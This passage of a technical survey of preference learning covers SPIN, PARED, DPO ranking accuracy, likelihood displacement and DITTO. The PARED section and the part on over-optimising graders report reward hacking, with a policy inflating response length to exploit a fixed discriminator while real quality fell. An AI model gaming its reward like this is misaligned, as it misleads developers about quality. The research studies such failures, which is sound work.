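SPIN begins with the same contrast, but training with it lowered scores much less. On the judge's scale, the SFT model scored 1.785 before SPIN and 1.769 after three rounds, while using the corresponding discriminator to choose the best of 50 responses gave 1.306. This is probably because SPIN also learns from the demonstrations themselves, while best-of-N depends entirely on the discriminator's score. Sun and van der Schaar write that SPIN failed to surpass the demonstrations, but on this task it scored higher than the demonstrations, which scored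 1.704.

#### What the better contrast measures

A discriminator that perfectly separates SFT samples from initial ones computes a quantity that developers can also get straight from the two models:

$$r(x,y) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x) - \log \pi_0(y\mid x),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the initial model. This is the SFT model's implicit reward, without the constant $\beta$ and with the initial model as the reference. It ranks A above B if fine-tuning raised A's probability by a larger factor. Sun and van der Schaar tried using it directly and got a win rate of 83.5% with 50 responses, slightly better than the discriminator's 80.5%, though it requires keeping both models in memory.

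Choosing the response with the highest value goes further in the direction that fine-tuning moved the model, and can go beyond the demonstrations. With the discriminator, the best of 50 responses scored 2.333, well above the demonstrations' 1.704. But this only works if that direction is mostly towards higher quality. Fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers also teaches the model GPT-4's verbs and formats, so comparing samples from the fine-tuned and initial models reduces source cues without removing them. Tian and Goel object that the method requires training an extra model, and that the fine-tuned model's samples are not guaranteed to all be better than the initial model's. Fine-tuning probably improved most of GPT-2's answers, since GPT-2 was a weak model even in 2024, but a model that already answers well might change more in style than in quality.

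Sun and van der Schaar also had GPT-4 compare the responses each reward model chose. On harmlessness, their discriminator's choices beat those of the preference-based reward model 42% to 23%, with the rest tied. On helpfulness, where they used the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, the discriminator's choices lost 32% to 38%. Responses chosen by either reward model beat the plain SFT model's in more than 93% of helpfulness comparisons. So a reward model trained on a good contrast between models can come close to one trained on human preferences, or do better. But the human preferences came from HH-RLHF, where people ranked responses from Anthropic's models, so these results don't show how the discriminator would compare with a reward model trained on new rankings of GPT-2's or Gemma's own samples.

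### PARED

Another way to keep a discriminator from using the wrong cues is to limit what it can see. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, reduce each response to eight numbers before the discriminator gets it. These are a helpfulness score, a harmlessness score, the response's length, and the shares of its text that belong to five topics found automatically in the data. Their method, PARED, uses

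$$D(x,y) = \sigma\big(w^{\top} P_2(\phi(x,y)) + b\big), \qquad r(x,y) = \log D(x,y),$$

where $\phi$ is the list of eight features and $P_2$ adds their squares and pairwise products, which makes 44 terms in total. Training fits only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, so a developer can read off how much each feature matters.

The discriminator can use differences in word choice, formatting, or quality only if they affect one of the eight features. Once the model's averages on the 44 terms match the expert's, the discriminator can do no better than guess, even if the responses differ in other ways.

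The helpfulness and harmlessness scores come from Gemma 3 27B, a larger language model that rates each response from 1 to 10. PARED needs no new preference labels, but it starts with these quality ratings, which the demonstrations don't contain. It learns from the demonstrations how to weigh the ratings against each other and against length and topic.

For their main experiments, Wiliński and colleagues had GPT-5.1 answer 2,000 HH-RLHF prompts twice, once for a general adult and once for a child aged about 9 to 13. They fitted a separate discriminator for each audience, since a good answer for an adult might be unsuitable for a child.

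#### Choosing the best of 16 answers

They first trained the discriminators to tell GPT-5.1's answers from those of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Then they sampled 16 answers from GPT-OSS-20B to each of 400 new prompts and compared the highest-scoring answer with a random one of the other 15. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and had to choose an answer each time. They counted a pair as a tie if Gemini chose different answers.

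| Audience | AUC | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.833 | 185 | 157 | 58 | 54.1% (48.8–59.3%) |
| Children | 0.910 | 198 | 118 | 84 | 62.7% (57.2–67.8%) |

The discriminators distinguished expert from generated text well but were much less useful for ranking generated text by quality. For adults, the result is consistent with choosing at random. For children, it is close to the 63% in the simple model above, where a large difference in style hid a small difference in quality.

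Wiliński and colleagues suggest another explanation. They saw little variety among the 16 candidate answers to a prompt, even though they had used eight different instructions to produce them. If all 16 answers are about equally good, even a perfect ranking can't improve much on a random choice.

This probably explains part of the result, but the ties suggest that it doesn't explain all of it. If the two answers in a pair were nearly identical, the judge's choice would often depend on their order, so there would be many ties. Only 15% of the adult pairs and 21% of the child pairs were ties. In most adult pairs, then, the judge consistently preferred one answer, and the discriminator picked that answer only slightly more than half the time. The discriminator also did better on the child pairs, although more of them were ties. If lack of variety were the main problem, we would expect it to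 do worse on them. The judge's consistent preferences might still have been based on small differences, though.

A control experiment by Wiliński and colleagues also provides some direct evidence of source cues. They compared two sets of GPT-5.1 answers, one written with the expert instructions and one with neutral instructions. The AUC was 0.676, compared with 0.875 for the original contrast when they pooled both audiences. This suggests that much of the original separation came from which model wrote the answer rather than from the expert instructions.

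#### Training on the discriminator's score

PARED worked better as a reward for training. Wiliński and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small instruction-following model, using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. As the model changed, they kept refitting the discriminator on its recent responses. They also tried SFT on the same 4,000 demonstrations, DPO with each demonstration preferred to a saved response from the model, and reinforcement learning on the plain average of the two Gemma scores. The same judge compared each trained model with the original Qwen model on 800 prompt-audience pairs.

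| Method | Starting model | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Original | 522 | 139 | 139 | 79.0% |
| DPO, demonstration preferred | Original | 214 | 242 | 344 | 46.9% |
| Average of Gemma scores | Original | 404 | 154 | 242 | 72.4% |
| PARED | Original | 439 | 170 | 191 | 72.1% |
| DPO, demonstration preferred | After SFT | 556 | 122 | 122 | 82.0% |
| Average of Gemma scores | After SFT | 494 | 175 | 131 | 73.8% |
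| PARED | After SFT | 599 | 99 | 102 | 85.8% |

DPO training changed many of the model's answers but, at 46.9%, did not improve them overall. Neither model sampled randomly in this test, so if training had changed nothing, the answers would have been identical and nearly every comparison would have been a tie. DPO did have the most ties of any method, 344, but in the other 456 comparisons the judge consistently preferred one of the two answers. Measuring how much the model changed would require the models' probabilities or a count of identical answers.

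The DPO run also lasted only 250 steps, compared with 1,250 for PARED, and used a fifth of PARED's learning rate. Its $\beta$ was fairly large at 0.5. A longer run with a smaller $\beta$ might have done better.

Running DPO with the same settings after SFT gave 82.0%, compared with 79.0% for SFT alone. The 95% intervals overlap (78.9–84.7% and 75.7–81.9%), so this gain could be due to chance. PARED reached 85.8%, and its interval (83.0–88.2%) lies entirely above SFT's. With only 500 demonstrations, PARED reached about 65% from either starting point, compared with 57.9% for SFT.

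#### How much came from the quality scores?

Starting from the original Qwen model, PARED did no better than training on the average of the Gemma scores, so the demonstrations seem to have added nothing beyond what the scores provided. The demonstrations mattered more after SFT, when training on the average lowered the win rate from 79.0% to 73.8% and PARED raised it.

The scoring instructions may explain this. Gemma gives a refusal only 1 or 2 points for helpfulness, even if the request was harmful, but 9 or 10 for harmlessness. Averaging the two scores weights them equally for every audience. The demonstrations show that answers for children should be more cautious, and PARED can adjust the weights to match. This information is useful, but only for combining existing scores.

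The advantage didn't carry over to a second model, Gemma 3 4B, where training on the average of the scores gave 75.9% after SFT, compared with 61.8% for PARED and 50.1% for SFT alone. On Qwen, with different prompts and with demonstrations generated by DeepSeek-V3.2, PARED did better than SFT from both starting points (71.7% and 66.6%, against 56.1%), but Wiliński and colleagues don't report results for training on the average scores with that dataset.

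The features also matched the test closely, as they did in Tian and Goel's main comparison. The instructions for GPT-5.1 asked for helpfulness and safety, Gemma scored helpfulness and harmlessness, and the judge's instructions put safety for the audience first and helpfulness second. PARED would be less able to distinguish E from A, because none of its features records whether an answer presents a disputed explanation as settled. The discriminator could detect this only if it affected Gemma's helpfulness score.

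PARED's success also did not depend on how well the discriminator separated the sources. In the run that started from the SFT model, the AUC was only 0.522 at the start and 0.539 near the end. Over the same period, a standard measure of the distance between the distributions of the model's features and the demonstrations' features rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236. Yet this run had the highest win rate. In the best-of-16 test, by contrast, discriminators with a high AUC ranked answers poorly. It is hard to say exactly what the reward taught the model after SFT. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that part of the measured gain may reflect the judge's preferences in style or length, since they relied on one judge.

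#### When the model exploited length

They also tested what happens if the discriminator stays fixed while the model trains. When they inspected the discriminator's weights, they found that it treated length as a sign of the expert. For adults, the terms involving only length added

$$2.57\,\ell + 2.75\,\ell^2$$

to the discriminator's logit, where $\ell$ is the number of tokens divided by 2,048. Going from 574 tokens to 1,480 adds about 2.4 to this sum, which multiplies the odds that the discriminator assigns to an expert author by more than ten. Length also interacts with the other features, so the full effect depends on the response.

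Training the SFT model with the fixed discriminator produced this change. The average response grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the AUC had fallen to 0.076, so the discriminator scored the model's responses above the expert's in about 92% of comparisons. But the model beat the original Qwen model only 58.1% of the time, down from 79.0% after SFT alone.

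Refitting the discriminator prevented this. Each refit gave half the weight to the original data and half to the model's recent responses and the matching demonstrations. If the model begins to write longer answers than the expert, length no longer indicates expert text, so the reward for length falls. With refitting, responses grew only from 553 to 648 tokens. In a direct comparison, the resulting model beat the one trained with a fixed discriminator 84.2% of the time.

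Wiliński and colleagues then repeated the experiment without length as a feature. The table shows win rates against the original Qwen model.

| Features | Starting model | Fixed discriminator | Refitted discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| With length | Original | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| With length | After SFT | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Without length | Original | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Without length | After SFT | 83.7% | 84.6% |

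Refitting made a large difference only when length was available and training started from the SFT model. When length was available but training started from the original model, the refitted version won 53.4% of the time in a direct comparison, which was inconclusive. Without length, the two versions gave about the same results from either starting point.

Leaving length out may have worked better than refitting for the model that hadn't had SFT, which scored 84.6% without length and 72.1% with it. The two sets of models were judged in separate rounds, so Wiliński and colleagues advise against comparing them directly. If the difference is real, it favours removing a known source cue before training. Refitting can correct for a cue nobody noticed in advance, but only after the model has started to exploit it, and the next difference the discriminator learns may have just as little to do with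 quality.

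## Do models trained on rankings learn fine preference differences?

When one model writes both responses in a pair, a judge can't favor one because of which model wrote it, so ranking avoids the source cues that mislead a discriminator. After training on rankings, Tian and Goel's traffic simulator ordered 84% of pairs correctly, but it generates motion rather than text, and its training pairs were far apart in quality. The evidence on text models is weaker, partly because researchers use "accuracy" for two different measures.

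### Two kinds of accuracy

Implicit-reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better response has the higher implicit reward. For A and B, this means that A has gained likelihood relative to B since training began. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the better response the higher likelihood. The two are related by

$$\log\frac{\pi(A\mid x)}{\pi(B\mid x)} = \frac{m}{\beta} - c, \qquad c = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A\mid x)},$$

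where $m$ is the margin and $c$ measures how strongly the reference model favours the worse response.

Suppose the preferred response A has 50 tokens, the rejected response B has 15, and the reference model gives every token a probability of 0.8. B starts about 2,500 times as likely as A. If DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ reaches an implicit reward margin of 0.5, A's likelihood relative to B rises by a factor of about 148. The implicit reward now ranks the pair correctly, but B is still about 17 times as likely as A.

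Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, prove that the likelihoods change order only when the pair's loss falls to $\log(1+e^{-\beta c})$. At $\beta = 0.1$, that requires the following:

| Reference model's odds for the worse response | Loss needed to reverse the order | Weighting factor at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.693 | 0.50 |
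| 2,500 to 1 | 0.377 | 0.31 |
| 22,000 to 1 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 10 trillion to 1 | 0.049 | 0.05 |

Odds of trillions to one are common between long texts, so DPO may have almost stopped training on a pair before its order changes.

Even perfect training wouldn't always reverse the order. If a share $\alpha$ of judges prefers A, the ideal DPO or RLHF solution satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(A\mid x)}{\pi^*(B\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

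With $\beta = 0.1$ and 88% of judges preferring A, the last factor is about 450 million, which easily outweighs B's initial advantage. With 55%, it is only 7.4, and B should remain about 330 times as likely as A. A wrong likelihood order on a close pair may therefore be optimal under the objective.

### How often did DPO correct a wrong order?

Chen, Malladi and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of more than a dozen open models on six preference datasets. Most of the preference-trained models scored below 60%. The table compares two models before and after DPO. The per-token figures use the average log-probability per token, which removes the direct penalty on longer responses.

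| Test data and measure | Zephyr 7B before | Zephyr 7B after | Tulu 2 7B before | Tulu 2 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, whole response | 46.2% | 46.5% | 46.7% | 46.1% |
| HH-RLHF, per token | 49.5% | 50.9% | 51.8% | 51.4% |
| AlpacaFarm, whole response | 41.5% | 42.1% | 41.9% | 42.1% |
| AlpacaFarm, per token | 54.5% | 54.3% | 53.2% | 53.4% |

DPO changed these scores by 1.4 points at most. The scores below 50% are probably due to length, because people tend to prefer longer responses, which have lower likelihoods. On one synthetic dataset, several models had per-token accuracy above 90%, but these included Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B before any preference training, so DPO can't explain the high scores.

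Chen, Malladi and colleagues also calculated what perfect training should achieve on AlpacaFarm, where four people judged each pair. The models fell 19 to 59 points short of the median estimate. But the researchers counted a unanimous vote of four as a 99.9% preference. If the true preference were 80%, all four judges would choose the better response 41% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, perfect training would then increase that response's odds by a factor of about a million, compared with $10^{30}$ for a 99.9% preference. The true shortfall is therefore probably smaller.

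Their training experiment is harder to dismiss. They ran DPO on HH-RLHF with GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, three times each, and tracked a sample of 1,000 training pairs. Losses fell and margins grew on most pairs. Yet in the Pythia run they describe in detail, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it initially ranked wrongly when validation loss was lowest. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit. The hardest pairs to correct were much longer than the easy ones, which generally had less ambiguous preferences.

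A loss with a fixed target can have the same problem. Identity preference optimization (IPO) trains the change in the log-ratio of the two responses' probabilities towards $1/(2\tau)$, where $\tau$ is a constant. At $\tau = 0.1$, the target is 5, the same change as in the moon example, so the IPO loss would be zero even though B would still be 17 times as likely as A. Chen, Malladi and colleagues suggest giving each pair its own target, large enough to overcome the reference model's preference. When a long response is paired with a short one, though, much of the increase in the target would only compensate for length.

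### What do more recent results measure?

Recent work mostly reports implicit-reward accuracy. Example code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) logs it as "pair accuracy", and Yu and colleagues call it "accuracy". *AgenticGen* (2026), which trains a model to plan and draft video advertisements, reports that accuracy rose from 50.2% to 57.4% after DPO, with the better-performing advertisement treated as preferred. But the first figure is based on likelihoods and the second on implicit rewards, so the increase doesn't show that ranking accuracy improved.

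Before DPO, a model's implicit rewards are all zero, so every comparison is a tie. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) counts a tie as half correct, which would give the untrained model an accuracy of 50%. Compared with that baseline, *AgenticGen*'s model learned something about which advertisements would do better, but not a lot.

Separate reward models can do better than implicit rewards. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, the implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model ordered 55.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 70.0% for a reward model of similar size. In picking the best of several responses, the implicit reward scored 31.1% and the reward model 49.2%. The two models learned from different data, so the type of reward may not explain the whole difference.

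These averages don't show how accuracy depends on the size of the quality gap. A model could score 57% by ordering very different responses well and similar ones at chance, or by doing slightly better than chance on both. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes a calibration check that could help distinguish these cases. It groups pairs by the reward model's predicted probability that one response wins, then compares that prediction with how often the response actually wins. If the labels were reliable, pairs with predictions near 50% would show whether the reward model can detect small differences.

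### Nearly identical responses

Suppose A and a revised version, A′, differ in one word. A calls its explanation of the moon illusion "settled" and A′ calls it "disputed". DPO's update for this pair depends on

$$\nabla\log\pi(A'\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(A\mid x).$$

As in SPIN, the gradients from the words before the difference cancel exactly. Those from the words after it nearly cancel if the model processes the two contexts similarly. If the full gradients for the two responses have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.99, their difference is only 14% as long as either one. The pair can then have little effect in a batch with pairs that differ more.

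This cancellation helps when the remaining word is the one that matters, but nearly all of the margin then has to come from that word. At $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 2 requires the odds of "disputed" against "settled" to grow by a factor of 485 million. If both words start at 30%, "disputed" can become at most 3.3 times as likely. The rest must come from making "settled" almost impossible, which could affect other answers where "settled" is correct.

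In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on pairs of similarly worded responses makes the preferred response less likely. They sorted pairs from UltraFeedback by edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, and ran DPO on separate sets of 512 pairs. At almost every level of similarity, the preferred responses became more likely on average. Similar wording was therefore a poor predictor of a drop in likelihood, but the experiment didn't measure whether the model learned the small differences between responses.

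The similarity of the model's internal representations of the responses mattered more. Razin and colleagues recommend choosing pairs whose representations are more distinct. Another possible remedy is to apply the loss only to the words that differ, as DRIFT does, but Liao and colleagues tested it on demonstrations paired with generated samples rather than on ranked pairs.

### Likelihood displacement

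Models trained on rankings also show the likelihood displacement that Wang, Chen and colleagues observed in SPIN. Preferred responses lose probability while their margin over rejected responses grows. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that preferred and rejected responses both lose likelihood on test data as well as training data.

Razin and colleagues show how the lost probability can go to an answer with the opposite meaning. A language model represents the context as a vector and computes each token's logit as the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector. Training on "No" over "Never" moves the context vector in the direction

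$$W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}.$$

Every token whose vector points that way gains, including tokens that appear in neither response.

For example, suppose the vectors are (2, 1) for "No", (3, 0) for "Never" and (−2, 1) for "Yes", where the first number roughly measures disagreement. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, 1), which points towards agreement. A full step in this direction changes the logits of "No", "Never" and "Yes" by −1, −3 and +3 respectively.

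| | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| After half a step | 68% | 3% | 29% |
| After a full step | 24% | 0.4% | 76% |

"No" gains on "Never" throughout, so both kinds of accuracy stay perfect while the model comes to answer "Yes".

Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They trained each model on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers, and averaged the largest fall in the preferred token's probability over ten prompts. Training OLMo 1B to prefer "No" over "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, while the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes" reduced the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" were among the tokens that gained. These models had first been through a round of SFT, but base models without it gave similar results.

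For longer responses, they derived a similarity measure called the CHES score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w,y_l) = \Big\langle \sum_k h_{w,k},\; \sum_k h_{l,k}\Big\rangle - \Big\|\sum_k h_{w,k}\Big\|^2.$$

Here $h_{w,k}$ and $h_{l,k}$ are the model's context vectors just before token $k$ of the preferred and unpreferred responses. On UltraFeedback, training on pairs with higher scores reduced the likelihood of the preferred responses more, while training on pairs with low scores increased it. Some of this may be due to length, since the score tends to be high when the unpreferred response is longer.

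#### Training on refusals that led to fewer refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to train Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B chat models to refuse unsafe requests. They sampled two responses per request from each model and marked refusals as preferred over non-refusals. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so they used a small reward model to rank the two.

After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates fell similarly on test prompts. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of non-refusals, also reduced refusals. Choosing the preferred response in such pairs at random gave a similar result, so the small reward model's preference labels don't explain the drop.

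To fix this, they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Refusal rates then rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well. Adding an SFT term for the preferred responses also kept refusal rates from falling, but filtering raised them more.

Filtering solves this problem by discarding many of the closest comparisons. That makes sense when the main aim is to refuse unsafe requests and it hardly matters which refusal the model gives. It doesn't help a developer who wants the model to learn why one refusal is slightly better than another.

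Displacement isn't always harmful. The probability may move to other wordings of the preferred answer, and Razin and colleagues think this often happens in general instruction-following, where DPO usually improves results. Ren and Sutherland offer a related explanation, the squeezing effect, in which the probability moves to tokens to which the model already gives high probability.

### Flat rewards

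Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model has a different problem with close responses. Its gradient, leaving out the KL penalty, is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the model's samples. If every sample gets the same reward, the gradient is zero, even if all the samples are bad. If the model gives A and B equally often and their rewards differ by 2, the gradient on the difference between their logits is 0.5. If their rewards differ by 0.1, it is 0.025.

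Some methods divide each reward's deviation from its group's mean by the group's standard deviation. Four samples scored 7.0, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1 then produce the same update as four scored 0, 0, 0 and 10. This restores the gradient, but if the extra 0.1 was an error, the model learns from it as strongly as from a real 10-point difference.

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) list vanishing gradients among the known problems of RLHF. They also found that methods that optimise win rates directly, including RLHF, did worse than theory predicted because they were hard to optimise. Optimisation success predicted performance better than the choice of objective did. They recommend training with several random seeds, which may avoid a bad run but can't add information to a flat reward.

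A more direct remedy is to grade the samples another way. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) studies cases where checking answers for correctness no longer gives a useful signal. It reports DPO runs on school mathematics problems using other scores, including ratings from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, ratings from the 1.7-billion-parameter model being trained, and a score that favours answers with low uncertainty. The margin grew steadily when the larger model supplied the ratings and stayed near zero when the smaller model rated its own answers. The uncertainty score produced the largest margin. But a large margin shows only that the model fitted the labels, and the uncertainty score may be easy to fit without being a good guide to quality.

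### Noise in near-ties

The small model's ratings were a poor substitute for the larger judge's. The average rank correlation between the two sets of ratings within a question was −0.20 on the school mathematics problems and +0.15 on a set of arithmetic sums. A weak judge may have little basis for ranking answers that are all about equally good.

Human judgments also become less reliable as responses get closer in quality. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the true difference in reward determines how often one vote identifies the better response and how many votes it takes for the majority to be right 95% of the time.

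| Difference in reward | Chance that one vote is right | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 88% | 3 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 11 |
| 0.2 | 55% | about 270 |

With one vote per pair, 45% of the labels in the last row are reversed, but DPO still gives them the same initial weight as reliable labels. The noise also limits testing, because even a perfect model would agree with only 55% of single votes on those pairs.

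More votes don't help if annotators want different things. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that no method can then reliably recover the ranking by average reward from pairwise labels alone. Suppose 70% of annotators find A better than B by 1 point and 30% find it worse by 4. A wins 52% of votes, although B has the higher average reward. A population in which everyone slightly preferred A could produce the same votes. To distinguish these cases, a developer would need to know which annotators gave which labels.

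### Over-optimising an imperfect grader

A grader's errors matter more when the samples are similar in quality. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with standard deviations $s_q$ and $s_e$. If a developer selects a high-scoring response, the expected share of its advantage that reflects true quality is

$$\frac{s_q^2}{s_q^2+s_e^2}.$$

With $s_e = 0.5$, this share is 80% when quality has a standard deviation of 1, but only 14% when it has a standard deviation of 0.2. Continued training on those scores would mostly favour whatever the grader overrates. For example, Wiliński and colleagues' model learned to write longer and longer answers for a fixed discriminator.

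Too much DPO training can also make a model's answers worse, even though DPO uses no separate grader. Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO and used a GPT-4-based judge to compare its answers to 500 prompts with the reference model's. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. Later, the win rate declined even though ranking accuracy kept rising and test loss kept falling.

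Zhang and Ranganath explain why this can happen. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs doesn't reflect how often the model writes those responses. They prove that only a form of win rate reflects both people's preferences and how often the model writes each response. They therefore recommend using win rates to decide which checkpoint of a DPO run to keep.

Developers usually limit over-optimisation during training by keeping the model close to the reference model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes $\beta$ as the setting that controls over-optimisation in DPO, and notes that its best value depends on the model and data. In a variant of DPO, Chen, Malladi and colleagues multiplied the reference model's log-ratio by a constant. When the constant was 1.25 or more, ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction. But keeping the model very close to the reference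 model makes it harder to correct pairs that the reference model ranks incorrectly.

### Do strength, finer segments or fresh samples help?

Training on the strength of preferences should help in principle. But ResponseRank's gains were in a reward model, and Yu and colleagues' refined version of DPO had a higher win rate, which doesn't show that a model can distinguish close responses. A strength signal can also be least reliable for near-ties, where the grader's error may be larger than the difference between the responses.

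Finer segments may help by showing the model where responses differ. Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, divide both responses into the same number of parts and apply the DPO loss to each part separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ADPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \log\sigma(m_i)\Big],$$

where $m_i$ is the margin between part $i$ of the preferred response and part $i$ of the unpreferred one. They tested this with Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, among other models. The last column gives length-corrected win rates.

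| Parts per response | GSM8K, Llama | GSM8K, Gemma | AlpacaEval 2, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 64.4% | 77.0% | 40.3% |
| 2 | 64.3% | 76.9% | 41.0% |
| 128 | 66.7% | 77.6% | 45.8% |
| 256 | 68.1% | 78.3% | 44.6% |
| 512 | 67.3% | 77.9% | 44.7% |

Dividing responses into many small parts worked better than using whole responses, but dividing them into two made little difference. Preferred responses also became more likely and unpreferred ones less likely, so this method may reduce likelihood displacement.

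It is less clear that the model learned finer distinctions. Nobody judged the parts separately, so every part of the preferred response counts as better than the part in the same position in the other response, even if it contains an error. Some of the improvement may come from a training signal that stays strong for longer than in ordinary DPO. If a total margin of 5 is spread evenly over 256 parts, each part has a weighting factor of 0.495, while DPO's factor for the pair has fallen to 0.0067. SimPO, which adjusts for length without dividing responses into parts, reached 44.7% on AlpacaEval 2, close to the best result in the table.

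Fresh samples have a clearer theoretical advantage because each round can use the latest model as its reference. In the moon example, B was 2,500 times as likely as A before the first round and 17 times as likely after it. A second round would restore the weighting factor to 0.5, and an equal proportional gain would make A about nine times as likely as B. Chen, Malladi and colleagues recommend this kind of repeated training, and Pan and colleagues found that including some of the model's own responses improved win rates.

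But fresh samples can also be too similar. Training on pairs of their own samples made Razin and colleagues' models refuse less often, and most of those pairs contained two refusals. As a model becomes more consistent, pairs of similar responses become more common and harder to judge.

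## Can demonstrations and rankings be combined?

Demonstrations and rankings supply different comparisons, so a developer can train on both. In the moon example, a demonstration places the expert answer E above the samples A and B, and a ranking places A above B. The table shows how strongly the first step of DPO-style training would push the probability of each response up (positive numbers) or down (negative numbers).

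| Pairs used in training | E | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| E over A, E over B | +1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A over B | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| All three | +1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |

Only the last row puts the three responses in the right order. The comparison of A with B is hard to get, and methods differ in what they assume about it. SPIN never compares two samples, so it needs no assumption. DITTO assumes that later versions of the model write better samples than earlier ones, and DPA-OMF, the traffic method, assumes that samples closer to the demonstration are better. LEOPARD and AIHF, which each fit a single reward to both kinds of data, leave the comparison to a judge.

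### DITTO

DITTO, which Shaikh and colleagues use to adapt a model to one person's writing, has five steps:

1. Fine-tune the model briefly on the demonstrations. The result is both the first version of the model and the reference model, which stays fixed.
2. Sample several responses to each demonstration's prompt from the current version.
3. Add them to an overall order, $\mathcal{D}_E \succ \mathcal{D}_t \succ \mathcal{D}_{t-1} \succ \dots \succ \mathcal{D}_0$, where $\mathcal{D}_E$ contains the demonstrations and $\mathcal{D}_t$ the samples from version $t$.
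4. Draw pairs from this order and train on them with the DPO loss.
5. Go back to step 2.

In each DITTO batch, 70% of the pairs compare a demonstration with a sample from the latest version of the model, and 20% compare one with a sample from an earlier version (replay). The other 10% compare a later version's sample with an earlier version's. Only these last pairs rank generated samples against each other, and they require no annotator. The ranking is coarse because all samples from one version share a grade, so DITTO never compares them with each other.

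The order also depends on each version being at least as good, on average, as the one before. Shaikh and colleagues don't guarantee this, but say their models tended to improve. Even when it holds, many pairs will be ranked in the wrong order, as in T-SPIN. If quality is normally distributed and the later version's average is half a standard deviation higher, the later sample is worse in 36% of pairs. If a round lowers the average by the same amount, 64% of the labels are wrong.

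Some rounds made the model worse. The win rate fell by 3.4% in the second round, though after four rounds it was 31.5% higher in relative terms than after one. Training for more than six rounds eventually degraded the model, probably through overfitting, and from then on the assumed order would be backwards on average.

#### Results with seven demonstrations

The main experiment used seven emails, blog posts or news articles from each of 20 authors as demonstrations. Shaikh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for each author, and GPT-4 judged which of two texts was closer to something the author had written. The table gives average win rates against the other methods.

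| Method | Emails and blogs | News |
|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% |
| SFT | 56.8% | 73.9% |
| SPIN | 51.6% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4 with the demonstrations in its prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% |

DITTO's average is about 12 points above SFT's and 20 above SPIN's. (One passage in the paper puts the gap with SPIN at 9.3 points, which doesn't fit these figures.) A second experiment measured people's preferences instead of resemblance. Sixteen participants each wrote four emails as demonstrations, then compared new emails without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons and SFT won 55.5%.

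To find out which parts mattered, Shaikh and colleagues changed one at a time on the emails and blogs.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full DITTO | 70.1% |
| No comparisons between versions of the model | 68.1% |
| No replay | 63.6% |
| All samples drawn at the start | 57.3% |
| Reference model updated each round, as in SPIN | 45.8% |

Ranking the samples by model version added only two points, less than DITTO's standard error of 2.3 points in the main experiment. Most of the benefit came from drawing fresh samples and keeping the reference model fixed. DITTO is therefore mainly an adversarial method, and its success is only weak evidence that coarsely ranking samples helps.

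The last row probably explains much of SPIN's poor results. Each round starts with the margins back at zero, so it pushes up the probability of the same seven texts at full strength again. Shaikh and colleagues suspect overfitting, which should be less of a problem with the tens of thousands of demonstrations SPIN was designed for.

They also state a condition under which DITTO is guaranteed to beat the person it imitates. It adds less than it seems to. Write $J(\pi)$ for the RLHF objective and $\pi^*$ for the model that maximises it. Then any model $\hat\pi$ satisfies

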